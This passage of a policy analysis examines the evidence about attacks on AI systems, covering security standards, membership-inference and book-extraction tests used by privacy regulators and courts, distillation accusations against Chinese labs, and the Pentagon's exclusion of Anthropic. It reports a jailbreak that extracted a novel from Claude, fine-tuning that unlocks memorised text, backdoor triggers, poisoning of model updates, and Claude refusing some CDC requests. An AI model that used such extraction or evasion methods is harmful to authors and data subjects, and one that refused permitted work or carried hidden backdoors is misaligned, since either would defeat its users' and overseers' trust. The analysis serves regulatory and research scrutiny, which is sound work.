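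ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) has 13 principles and uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It requires developers and the organisations that run AI systems to ensure that the systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", a phrase that did not appear in the May 2024 draft. Developers who train models on public data must record where the data came from, because they may discover poisoning only after training, if at all. Companies that offer outsiders access to a model through an API (an interface for other software) must apply controls against attacks through it, such as limiting the rate of queries.

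Most of these requirements are sensible, but "withstand" is difficult to interpret. The standard does not specify a maximum attack success rate, how skilled the attacker should be or how many attempts a tester should make. An agent protected by MetaSecAlign, for example, would look secure when tested with static attacks but insecure when tested with adaptive ones. ETSI has a separate document on assessing whether a system conforms, so how demanding this requirement is will depend largely on the tests that assessors choose. The standard states that some risk will remain after an organisation has applied its controls.

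The standard presented no new evidence about attacks. Its references are other standards, laws, guidance and security frameworks, including the 2023 guidelines and several of the frameworks that Garraghan had found citing one another. ETSI (2026) announced the standard as a defence against "growing and increasingly sophisticated cyber threats" but gave no figures for the growth. Experts from many countries reviewed the text, which probably made it clearer and more practical, but their approval doesn't show how often attacks happen.

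Adoption by ETSI also makes the requirements harder to avoid. An organisation that follows the standard should ensure that its outside suppliers do too, so a small developer might have to comply to keep a large customer. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) says that the standard is "positioned to support" the security provisions of the EU's AI Act, but that a joint committee of two other standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for the standards that will underpin the Act. Following EN 304 223 may therefore help a company prepare for the Act without proving that it complies.

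The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) makes the main argument for a separate AI standard, which is that AI differs from other software in ways such as its exposure to data poisoning and prompt injection. This argument does not depend on incident counts. The experiments described earlier support it, and ordinary software rules don't fully address either problem. This is a good reason to write specific guidance, but it doesn't settle how much companies should have to spend on following it.

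### Binding rules in the European Union

The EU has gone further than Britain. Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Many systems used in recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure count as high-risk. Where appropriate, the protection must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. A large company that breaks the rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

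DSIT's reasoning about regulation implies that a binding rule like this needs more evidence than the British code. The Act reduces that burden of evidence by covering only certain uses and by requiring measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Because the measures must fit the risks, evidence about attacks remains important after the law has passed. A company that screens job applications should take hidden text in résumés seriously, because there are counts of applicants using it. The same company would have a weaker case for expensive protection against calculated adversarial examples.

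The Article's list of attacks reflects the research available when the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021. It does not name prompt injection, though its wording on inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake could cover it. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, partly because the supporting standards were not ready.

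### Guidance and testing in the United States

NIST's taxonomy of attacks, by contrast, is voluntary guidance that defines terms and describes possible defences. Garraghan quotes NIST's view that no existing method protects machine learning against every kind of attack. A law requiring complete protection would therefore be impossible to obey.

NIST's centre CAISI has tested agents itself and helped analyse the 2026 contest, producing evidence on how well attacks work that the British research lacked. In January 2026 it asked companies and researchers for information about threats to AI agents and ways to secure them. CAISI's tests are a much better basis for deciding how to evaluate an agent than a list of case studies. But they don't measure how often criminals attack agents in use, so an American regulator who wanted to estimate the benefits of a binding rule would lack much the same figures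 as DSIT did.

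## How do privacy regulators and courts use tests of what models reveal about their training data?

Under European data protection law and in some copyright cases, the outcome can depend on whether anyone could extract training data from a model, even if no criminal has ever tried. Privacy regulators want developers to show that extraction is very unlikely, whereas people who sue developers only need to show that it is possible. So far, tests have been much better at showing that extraction is possible, because a test that recovers nothing is much harder to interpret. Researchers have recovered nearly whole books from some models, and a German court accepted reproduced song lyrics as proof that a model contained them.

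### When does a model count as anonymous?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people. Many models are trained on such information, so the Irish privacy regulator asked whether a finished model still counts as personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, replied that this depends on the model. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) treats a model as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data by querying it, deliberately or by accident, are both "insignificant". Regulators must consider every means that people are reasonably likely to use, given its cost and the available technology.

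The GDPR doesn't apply to an anonymous model, so people can't use the law to demand, for example, that the developer remove their data. The Opinion adds that if a developer collects data unlawfully but then makes the model anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect whether later use of the model is lawful. Developers therefore have a strong reason to report tests that found no personal data.

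The Opinion doesn't specify how low a probability must be to count as "insignificant". National regulators decide case by case, and may expect less testing of a model that only a few employees can use than of a public one. The developer has the burden of proof, so if a regulator can't confirm from the developer's documents that the model is anonymous, it can find that the developer has failed to demonstrate compliance. The EDPB also warns that passing tests of well-known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks".

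The French regulator, CNIL, turned this into a procedure, which it announced in July 2025 (CNIL, 2025). CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) lists signs that a developer should test a model by attacking it. These signs include names or faces in the training data, rare or duplicated records, many parameters relative to the amount of data, and published attacks on similar models. CNIL expects most models trained on personal data to need such tests.

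CNIL advises developers to start with the easiest attacks. In one of its examples, a hospital trains a language model on public text and then fine-tunes it on patients' reports. Simple queries to the model recover personal data that was in the public text. The hospital can stop there and assume that the patients' data is equally exposed, or it can try more difficult attacks to find out how exposed the patients' data is.

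A developer can also put a model that isn't anonymous inside a system with access limits and output filters. If attack tests show that extracting personal data through the system is sufficiently unlikely, the GDPR may not apply to its use. CNIL recommends repeating the analysis as attacks improve. If the model later leaks personal data, the developer may not be at fault if the original analysis was thorough and nobody could have foreseen the new attack. However, the developer may have to notify CNIL within 72 hours, and CNIL can require it to retrain or withdraw the model.

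### How is a membership test scored?

The EDPB and CNIL both list membership tests, which check whether a particular record was in the training data, among the attacks a developer might try. Researchers evaluate such a test on records they already know to be members or non-members. The test gives each record a score, and the researchers choose a threshold and count every record above it as a member. The true-positive rate is the share of actual members above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members above it.

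A common summary of a test's performance is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the test gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Like average accuracy, the AUC describes performance across all records, so a test that fails on most people but is almost always right about a few can still have an AUC near 0.5.

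In an invented example, a hospital has trained a model on 1,000 patients with a rare disease. An attacker has a list of those patients mixed with 100,000 other people. Test A flags 60% of the patients and 40% of the others. Test B flags only 10% of the patients, but just 0.01% of the others. For Test B:

Share of flagged people who are patients = (0.10 × 1,000) ÷ (0.10 × 1,000 + 0.0001 × 100,000) = 100 ÷ 110 ≈ 91%

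| Test | Average accuracy on equal numbers of patients and others | Patients flagged | Others flagged | Share of flagged people who are patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 600 | 40,000 | 1.5% |
| B | 55% | 100 | 10 | 91% |

Test A has the better average accuracy but reveals almost nothing, since about 1% of the people on the list were patients anyway. Test B reveals the illness of 100 people with near certainty. Unlike average accuracy, the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate would expose this danger. This measure also fits the EDPB's rule better, because the rule requires the likelihood of extraction to be insignificant for every person in the training data, not just for the average person.

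### How well do membership tests work on language models?

Some earlier studies reported AUCs of about 0.8 for membership inference attacks on language models, but the way they split their data probably inflated the results. They treated texts from before a model's training cutoff as members and later texts as non-members. Newer texts differ in other ways, such as the events they mention, so a program that guessed each text's date could score well without examining the model. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) points out this flaw and notes that the attacks often barely beat guessing in controlled tests.

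Hayes and colleagues tested whether those attacks were too weak. They used one of the strongest known methods, which compares a model's error on a text with the errors of many reference models, some trained on that text and some not. This required more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. They chose the training texts at random from one collection of web text, so an attack could not identify them by date.

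When models were trained on each text once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Larger models were not consistently more exposed. Repetition mattered more than size, and one model trained on its data ten times reached an AUC of 0.797.

Even among the 1,000 texts that the test rated most likely to be in one model's training data, only 713 were in it. Guessing would have found about 500, because half the texts in the experiment were training data. If only 1% of the texts an attacker checked had been in the training data, about 2% of the texts that an equally powerful test flagged would have been in it.

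The study used small models by current standards, so a developer can't cite it as proof that a much larger model is safe. It does suggest that tests that save compute by omitting reference models will usually find little, and that a developer who runs only those tests has little evidence that a model is safe.

Membership tests are also poor evidence that a developer used someone's data. To estimate the chance of a false accusation, the accuser must know how the same model would have scored the record without training on it, which an outsider rarely knows. The EDPB's Opinion cites a 2024 paper on this problem by Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr, *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*.

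A record that is easy to identify as part of a model's training data may still be almost impossible to extract from the model. Among the 713 texts that Hayes and colleagues correctly identified as training data, the easiest to extract would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A regulator therefore can't infer the result of an extraction test from that of a membership test, or vice versa.

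### How much of a book can a model reproduce?

Extraction is usually stronger evidence than a membership test, because a long and distinctive passage is very unlikely to appear by chance. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured extraction for 200 books and 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%.

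That threshold is strict. A model that gave every correct token a 90% probability would reproduce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. The researchers also tested the method on books published after a model's training, and on a model whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. Almost nothing passed the threshold in these tests except copyright notices and famous quotations, so the method rarely counts chance matches as memorization.

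Most models had memorised very little of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 0.6% of passages chosen at random from a large collection of books, but it had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. The table compares the Harry Potter novel with *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Minimum probability of reproducing a passage | Share of *Harry Potter* covered | Share of *Sandman Slim* covered |
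|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.9% | 0.38% |
| 10% | 75.4% | 0.28% |
| 50% | 43.3% | 0.12% |

These figures come from short passages, and each required a prompt taken from the book. But the researchers also got the model to produce a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page Harry Potter novel from its first few words.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reproducing their training data. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models*. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced 77% and 70% of the same novel without any attempt to bypass their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 96% after a jailbreak, while GPT-4.1 stopped after 4%. The high figures came from a few very popular books and are not typical. Most of the experiments recovered 10% or less, even though the researchers mostly chose books that they already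 knew another model had memorised.

### Does a failed test show safety?

Ordinary testing could have led a developer to conclude wrongly that GPT-4o did not store books. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that the released model produced no copied passage longer than 26 words from any of 81 books. The researchers then fine-tuned it and two other models to turn plot summaries into passages. After fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone, the models reproduced long passages by more than 30 other authors, including single passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect, so the models had almost certainly stored the books during their original training.

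The paper's main figure, that models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, needs careful interpretation because it counts every match of five words or more. In the tests on other authors, 77% of the matching text was in runs of fewer than ten words and only 5.6% was in runs of at least 50. But models reproduced much more of some books in long runs. For example, GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words.

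This result matters for the EDPB's rule because developers sell fine-tuning as a service. Where customers can buy it, fine-tuning is surely a means someone is reasonably likely to use, so a test that leaves it out is incomplete. A company that offers only a chatbot, without access to the model itself, has a better case for leaving it out.

Small choices in a test can also hide what a model has stored. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with prompts of 50 tokens, but nearly 80% with prompts of 800. Tests that require an exact match also miss near-copies. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) reports passages that a model would never reproduce exactly but would reproduce almost exactly more than 85% of the time. An exact-match test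 would miss a leaked medical record with one comma missing, though the leak would harm the patient just as much as an exact copy.

A test's result also depends on the number of attempts. If a prompt makes a model reveal somebody's address 0.1% of the time, and each answer is independent, a tester who tries the prompt n times has a 0.999ⁿ chance of never seeing the address.

| Attempts | Chance of seeing no leak |
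|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |

If a million users sent that prompt, about 1,000 of them would receive the address. A regulator deciding whether a likelihood is "insignificant" therefore needs to know both the chance per query and the number of people who use the model.

When a test recovers no personal data from a model, the result is more informative if the developer has first run the test on something the model is known to have memorised. If the test can't recover that either, it is too weak to show that personal data is safe. The developer could also plant invented personal records in the training data and check how many the test recovers. Neither step would rule out a better attack in future, but a regulator would know what the test could find.

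### How have courts treated the evidence?

In the clearest European case on memorised text, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI in the Munich Regional Court over the lyrics of nine well-known authors. According to *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT* (Klos, 2025), nobody disputed that OpenAI had used the lyrics for training. GEMA therefore didn't need a membership test, and the parties disputed whether the models had memorised the lyrics.

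On 11 November 2025 the court largely ruled for GEMA. PwC's *LG München* explains that the judges compared the lyrics with the chatbot's answers and ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. Researchers make the same inference from extracted books. The judges concluded that the lyrics were present in the models' parameters, so the models contained unlawful copies. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, reports that a German exception for text and data mining covered the preparation of training data but not the training itself.

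The effort needed to extract text from a model can affect who is held responsible in court, even when everyone accepts that the extraction works. Thyagarajan, in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright*, reports that in the court's view, simple prompts did not shift liability from OpenAI to the user. Writing about American law, Cooper and colleagues similarly argue that a developer should bear more responsibility if a simple request produces the text, and less if an adversarial user, such as a plaintiff's lawyer, has to try hundreds or thousands of prompts.

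OpenAI's appeal is before the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, and was still undecided on 31 July 2026. That day, the lower court also ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, an AI music company. *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de, says the case concerned six songs, including "Forever Young", which Suno admitted using during development. A central question was again whether the AI stored the songs, according to Tageblatt's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* (2026). The Suno ruling isn't final either. Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, reports that Suno must pay damages, but *KI-Urteil* says damages are not finally settled.

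A week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. In Getty Images v Stability AI, it held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" because it did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Getty had not argued that the model stored them, so the ruling doesn't show that the court considered an extraction test and rejected it. Getty argued instead that the model was unlawful because making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. It had already dropped its claim about the training itself, for lack of evidence that the training took place in Britain. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal.

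American authors have had less success with this kind of evidence. In 2025 cases against Anthropic and Meta, judges held that training a language model on books can be fair use, which American copyright law permits without the owner's consent. Ahmed and colleagues note that both judges pointed out the lack of compelling evidence that the models could reproduce the authors' books.

That gap in the evidence probably reflected the facts for most of the authors who sued Meta, since Cooper and colleagues found that the Llama models had memorised very little of their books. In at least one clear exception, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, who also sued. Because the results vary so much between books, the researchers argue that memorisation claims are badly suited to class actions, in which one case decides the rights of a whole group.

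Both sides in these disputes can choose evidence that suits them. A songwriter's lawyers will present the songs that a model reproduces. This is fair when the claim concerns those songs, but it would be a misleading measure of how much the model has stored overall. Developers can cite a low average, which may hide a few works that the model has stored almost completely. Liu and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2023 statement to the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies" of what they learn from, a claim so general that one well-controlled extraction is enough to refute it.

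### Does a successful test show harm?

Extracting a book from a model proves that the model can reproduce it, but not that anyone has lost a sale. Cooper and colleagues doubt that many people would use a model this way, because there are easier ways to pirate a book. They conclude that damages could still threaten the survival of companies that train such models. American courts can award up to $150,000 for each infringed work, and if a model counts as a copy, every download of it might count as another infringement. Courts can make these awards without proof of the actual loss, so the size of an award is not a measurement of harm.

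The book experiments are also a poor guide to personal data. Models are more likely to memorise popular novels because the text and quotations from it appear many times on the web, while a private person's medical record might appear only once in the training data. That record could still be at risk, since CNIL warns that models also tend to memorise rare and unusual records. But the share of *Harry Potter* that a model can reproduce doesn't show how many patients are at risk. To estimate that, researchers would have to test whether models reproduce personal records or realistic invented ones.

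The harm from a successful membership test depends on what membership reveals. Learning that a public web page was in a chatbot's training data tells an attacker almost nothing about the person who wrote it, whereas learning that a patient was in a rare-disease model's training data may reveal the patient's illness. CNIL gives the less obvious example of a model trained to recognise household appliances from electricity use. If few of the homes in the training data had a particular appliance, the model's unusual confidence could reveal which homes took part in the study.

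The GDPR applies even when no one has been harmed. This is reasonable, because people rarely find out that a stranger has obtained their data from a model, and a rule that depended on complaints would protect very few of them. But because the law doesn't require harm, a regulator's finding that a model is not anonymous shows only that extraction is feasible, and it shouldn't be counted as a data breach. The added risk may be small if the same information is already on a public website. It is larger for a person who has had a page taken down, because the model may still hold a copy that they can't see or easily remove.

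## How have claims about attacks been used against particular companies and countries?

In 2026, American AI developers accused Chinese companies of copying their models, two House committee chairmen warned about American businesses' use of Chinese models, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. There is fairly good evidence that copying took place, but Anthropic, which gave the most detailed account, did not measure how much the copiers gained. The Pentagon's evidence against Anthropic concerned what the company might do, not an attack that had happened. One court struck down the label and another upheld a parallel one, largely because the labels were based on two laws that define the risk differently.

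### What the developers said about distillation

OpenAI began privately raising concerns about distillation soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. On 12 February 2026 it sent a memo to the House select committee on China. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek in the memo of free-riding on American laboratories and said it had detected new, disguised methods of getting past its defences. Google Threat Intelligence Group's report of the same month describes one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Google's Gemini models.

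Anthropic followed on 23 February with separate figures for three Chinese companies, which add up to its total of over 16 million exchanges.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Share of total | What the company was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 1% | Reasoning, grading of answers, and harmless rewordings of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | About 20% | Agents, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
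| MiniMax | Over 13 million | About 79% | Coding by agents and use of software tools |

DeepSeek, the company OpenAI complained about, accounts for only about 1% of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic counted, so the total provides little evidence about DeepSeek in particular. The two accusations don't conflict, since DeepSeek may have copied more from OpenAI than from Anthropic.

Anthropic identified the companies by matching internet addresses, payment methods and details attached to the requests. It says these led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours. Other companies had seen some of the same activity on their own systems. If this description is accurate, the attribution is probably right, because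 an innocent explanation would have to account for several different signs. But Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check its account.

The counts are less certain than the copying. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the three companies got around this through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic had to tell them apart by patterns, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at one skill, and it gives no error rate. Some of the 24,000 accounts may have mostly served other customers.

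DeepSeek had answered part of the accusation in September 2025, when *Nature* published the company's R1 paper. It said that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, although its web data included pages that contained some. That reply concerned R1 and came before Anthropic reported the 150,000 exchanges, so it doesn't address them.

### How the accusation grew

Some press coverage overstated Anthropic's accusation. Anthropic wrote that the companies had extracted Claude's abilities "illicitly", in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. The Hacker News (2026) changed this to "illegally". Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had alleged a violation of "corporate law", though it also quoted the original wording. Breaking a supplier's terms does not necessarily break a law, and whether it did here would depend on the country and on how the companies obtained the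 accounts.

In written testimony to the House China committee in April 2026, Mahmood stated that all major American AI companies, including Google, had accused Chinese companies of distillation attacks. The testimony cites Google's threat tracker, but in the tracker's February edition, Google attributed copying attempts to researchers and private companies around the world. That edition supports the claim that people try to copy Gemini, but not the claim that Google had accused Chinese companies.

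In an April memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios also accused foreign actors, and China specifically, of distillation campaigns, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. He warned that these actors could sell products that appear to match American ones on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, and could deliberately strip out security protections.

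Anthropic argues that distillation transfers powerful abilities, which foreign governments could use for cyberattacks and surveillance. But if copied models only appear comparable on selected benchmarks, they are a commercial threat to American companies and a smaller military one. Officials who want to make both the commercial and military arguments need to know how much real ability the copying transfers.

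### Did the copying make Chinese models better?

Anthropic says that the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models, but its post contains no test of this. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much a model gained from them, because a few thousand well-chosen answers might teach it more than millions of repetitive ones.

Researchers could measure the effect of distillation by training two copies of the same model, one on Claude's answers and the other on the same number of answers from a model the laboratory already had. If the copies performed equally well, distillation from Claude would have saved some work but transferred little ability. Anthropic could run this test with an openly available Chinese model. It also detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the resulting model, so it could have checked whether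 that model improved more on the skills MiniMax had targeted than on others.

Even if distillation has a large effect, it adds risk only by letting a laboratory get a capable model sooner or more cheaply. Anthropic argues that copied models are unlikely to keep safeguards, such as those that stop people from using AI to develop biological weapons. But a laboratory that built an equally capable model without copying could also leave them out.

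### Testing the case against distillation

Anthropic has the most difficulty with the first two of the four tests for evidence chosen to fit a policy. It supported export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips, before it published this evidence. It is also hard to think of a result that would have counted against the controls. If Chinese laboratories had progressed slowly, people would have concluded that the controls were working. They progressed quickly, and Anthropic argues that this supports the controls too, because the laboratories copied American models and needed advanced chips to do it at scale. The argument may be right, but it would be more convincing if Anthropic said what would weaken it, such as a Chinese model that matched Claude without distillation.

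The third test is whether both sides face the same standard. American developers have defended training on books without the authors' permission as fair use, yet they object when competitors train on their models' answers without permission. Fortune also raises the question of where standard industry practice begins. The comparison isn't exact, since Anthropic's complaint covers false accounts and violations of its terms as well as copying. Still, a developer that wants governments to treat unauthorised distillation as a security threat should explain why unauthorised use of other people's work is different.

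All the accusers would gain from action against cheaper rivals. The best argument for acting on their word is that waiting for proof of harm would let competitors keep copying for years. That is enough to justify closing false accounts and sharing technical warnings with other developers, as Anthropic says it does. The accused companies' best defence is that nobody independent has checked the attribution or measured any benefit from copying. Export restrictions also affect companies that copied nothing, so a government considering them should first inspect the records behind the accusations, in confidence if necessary.

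### Chinese models that anyone can download

Anthropic warned that the danger multiplies if copied models have open weights, meaning their developers publish the parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, reported on whether the government should restrict open-weight models in general. It asked what risk they add beyond closed models and existing technology. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions, but did not rule out future ones and recommended that the government keep monitoring the risks.

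In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees called American companies' use of Chinese models a security risk and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, they found that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairmen warned that removing the models later would take years.

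A model's widespread use indicates how many companies would suffer if somebody had tampered with it, but not whether anybody has. Proof of tampering would be something like a trigger phrase that makes a particular model write insecure code. Because the weights are public, other researchers could download the same file and check.

A developer could in principle tamper with its own model in this way, since it controls all the training data and has far more access than the outside attacker in the poisoning experiment by Souly and colleagues. Ordinary tests would probably miss a backdoor unless they included its trigger. Passing these tests is therefore weak evidence that a Chinese model is safe, but the same is true of any American model whose training outsiders can't inspect.

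A model may also be easy for outsiders to attack even if its developer is honest. A company choosing a model for an agent would learn more about this risk from the model's own results than from its country of origin. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, resisted attacks better than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but another Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, was the most susceptible to reused attacks.

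Some common worries about Chinese AI services don't apply to downloaded weights. A company that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send any data to the developer, and the developer can't alter that copy afterwards. The developer could still have built in something harmful before release, or could do so in a later version that the company chooses to install.

The chairmen's position conflicts less with NTIA's than it first appears to. NTIA considered restrictions on open models from any country, whereas the chairmen mainly propose limiting what federal contractors and operators of sensitive infrastructure can use. A narrower rule needs less evidence, particularly if replacing a model later would be slow. But companies benefit from using cheap, capable models, and American developers would gain customers from a ban. Applying the third test fairly would mean asking whether the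 chairmen would accept the same evidence as grounds for excluding an American model.

### Why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic

The Pentagon excluded Claude, an American model, and part of its argument was about what the developer, Anthropic, might build into the next version. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next.

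| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Secretary of War Pete Hegseth threatens to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk unless it accepts "all lawful uses" by 27 February |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth publicly directs the department to make the designation |
| 2 March | Under Secretary Emil Michael completes a four-page memo describing the risk |
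| 3 March | Hegseth signs the formal designation |
| 4 March | Michael emails Anthropic about new contract wording and writes that the two sides are "very close" |

Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Anthropic answered that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. It said that an installed model doesn't change, that it can't see what the Pentagon asks the model, and that the Pentagon and cloud providers test each new version before use. The government did not rebut these claims.

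The Pentagon then changed its argument. On 17 March, Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, Michael discussed only the risk from updates, and the government's lawyers eventually described the threat as "model poisoning" in a future version. Such sabotage would be an attack on a machine learning system, and Anthropic has the access to attempt it, as does every other developer whose models the Pentagon uses.

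The government also relied on two incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency suspected malice. In the second incident, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that media accounts in the record identified this as the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

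In the first incident, a product applied restrictions that its developer had disclosed, and in the second, someone asked a question, so neither was an attack. Both may still be relevant to a military buyer that needs to know whether a tool will work on command.

### What evidence did the courts require?

The Pentagon had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation under the first law. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion under the second by two votes to one (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

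| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add a function, or otherwise subvert a system | Also extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Must an attack have happened? | No | No |
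| Evidence required of hostile intent | Some basis for suspecting covert sabotage | None |
| Was the exclusion punishment for speech? | Yes | No |

Both laws concern risks, so neither court asked for proof of a past attack. Judge Lin held that the first law covers hidden acts such as malicious code, and that the government had not explained why an open contract dispute led it to fear secret sabotage. The appeals majority held that motive was irrelevant under the second law. In a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes, the majority accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude "with noble intentions" but ruled that the definition depends on what the company does. It had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the first, narrower law.

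The majority also responded to the point about access, reasoning that even if Anthropic could not change an installed model, the Pentagon would eventually have to adopt new versions, and Anthropic's training would shape each of them.

The appeals court stressed that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude itself, and that these had stopped the model from doing things government users asked for. Judge Lin stressed that the usage policy in dispute was only a contract, which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. Both points are accurate, because Claude has trained restrictions as well as contractual ones. But evidence that the commercial model refused a health agency's request doesn't establish that the government version would refuse the kind of order the contract dispute was about.

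Anthropic's refusal to sign was also much better evidence for one risk than for the other. Suppose that one supplier in 10,000 would secretly sabotage its product, and that a saboteur is five times as likely as an honest supplier to refuse a contract term in public. Then:

Chance that a supplier who refuses is a saboteur = 5 ÷ (5 + 9,999) ≈ 0.05%

These invented figures probably favor the Pentagon's case, since a saboteur would have good reason to sign and avoid attention. The refusal was direct evidence of a different risk, that Anthropic would not agree to everything the Pentagon wanted to do. The appeals court upheld the exclusion on this second kind of risk, which is about control over a product. Its ruling does not show that Claude contains a backdoor or that Anthropic is likely to plant one.

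### Was the Pentagon's evidence chosen to fit its decision?

The order of events suggests that the decision to designate Anthropic came before the risk assessment. Hegseth threatened the designation before anyone had written the risk memo, and Michael completed the memo one business day after the public order. The only earlier document offered in support was a contractor's background report from 26 February, and Judge Lin found that it did not provide evidence of the risks. Before 2 March the Pentagon had identified no supply-chain risk from Anthropic, despite an 18-month security vetting. The government replied that officials may prefer an outcome before they study it. Judge Lin accepted that this can be lawful, but noted that the agency in the case the government cited had taken six weeks to reconsider.

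The designation also remained in place after losing its main factual argument, that Anthropic could interfere with an installed model. Hegseth's ultimatum likewise suggests that the designation did not depend on whether Anthropic could tamper with its models. Anthropic could have avoided the designation by signing, but it would still have been just as able to poison an update. Hegseth had also threatened, as an alternative, to use a law that would have treated Claude as essential to national security.

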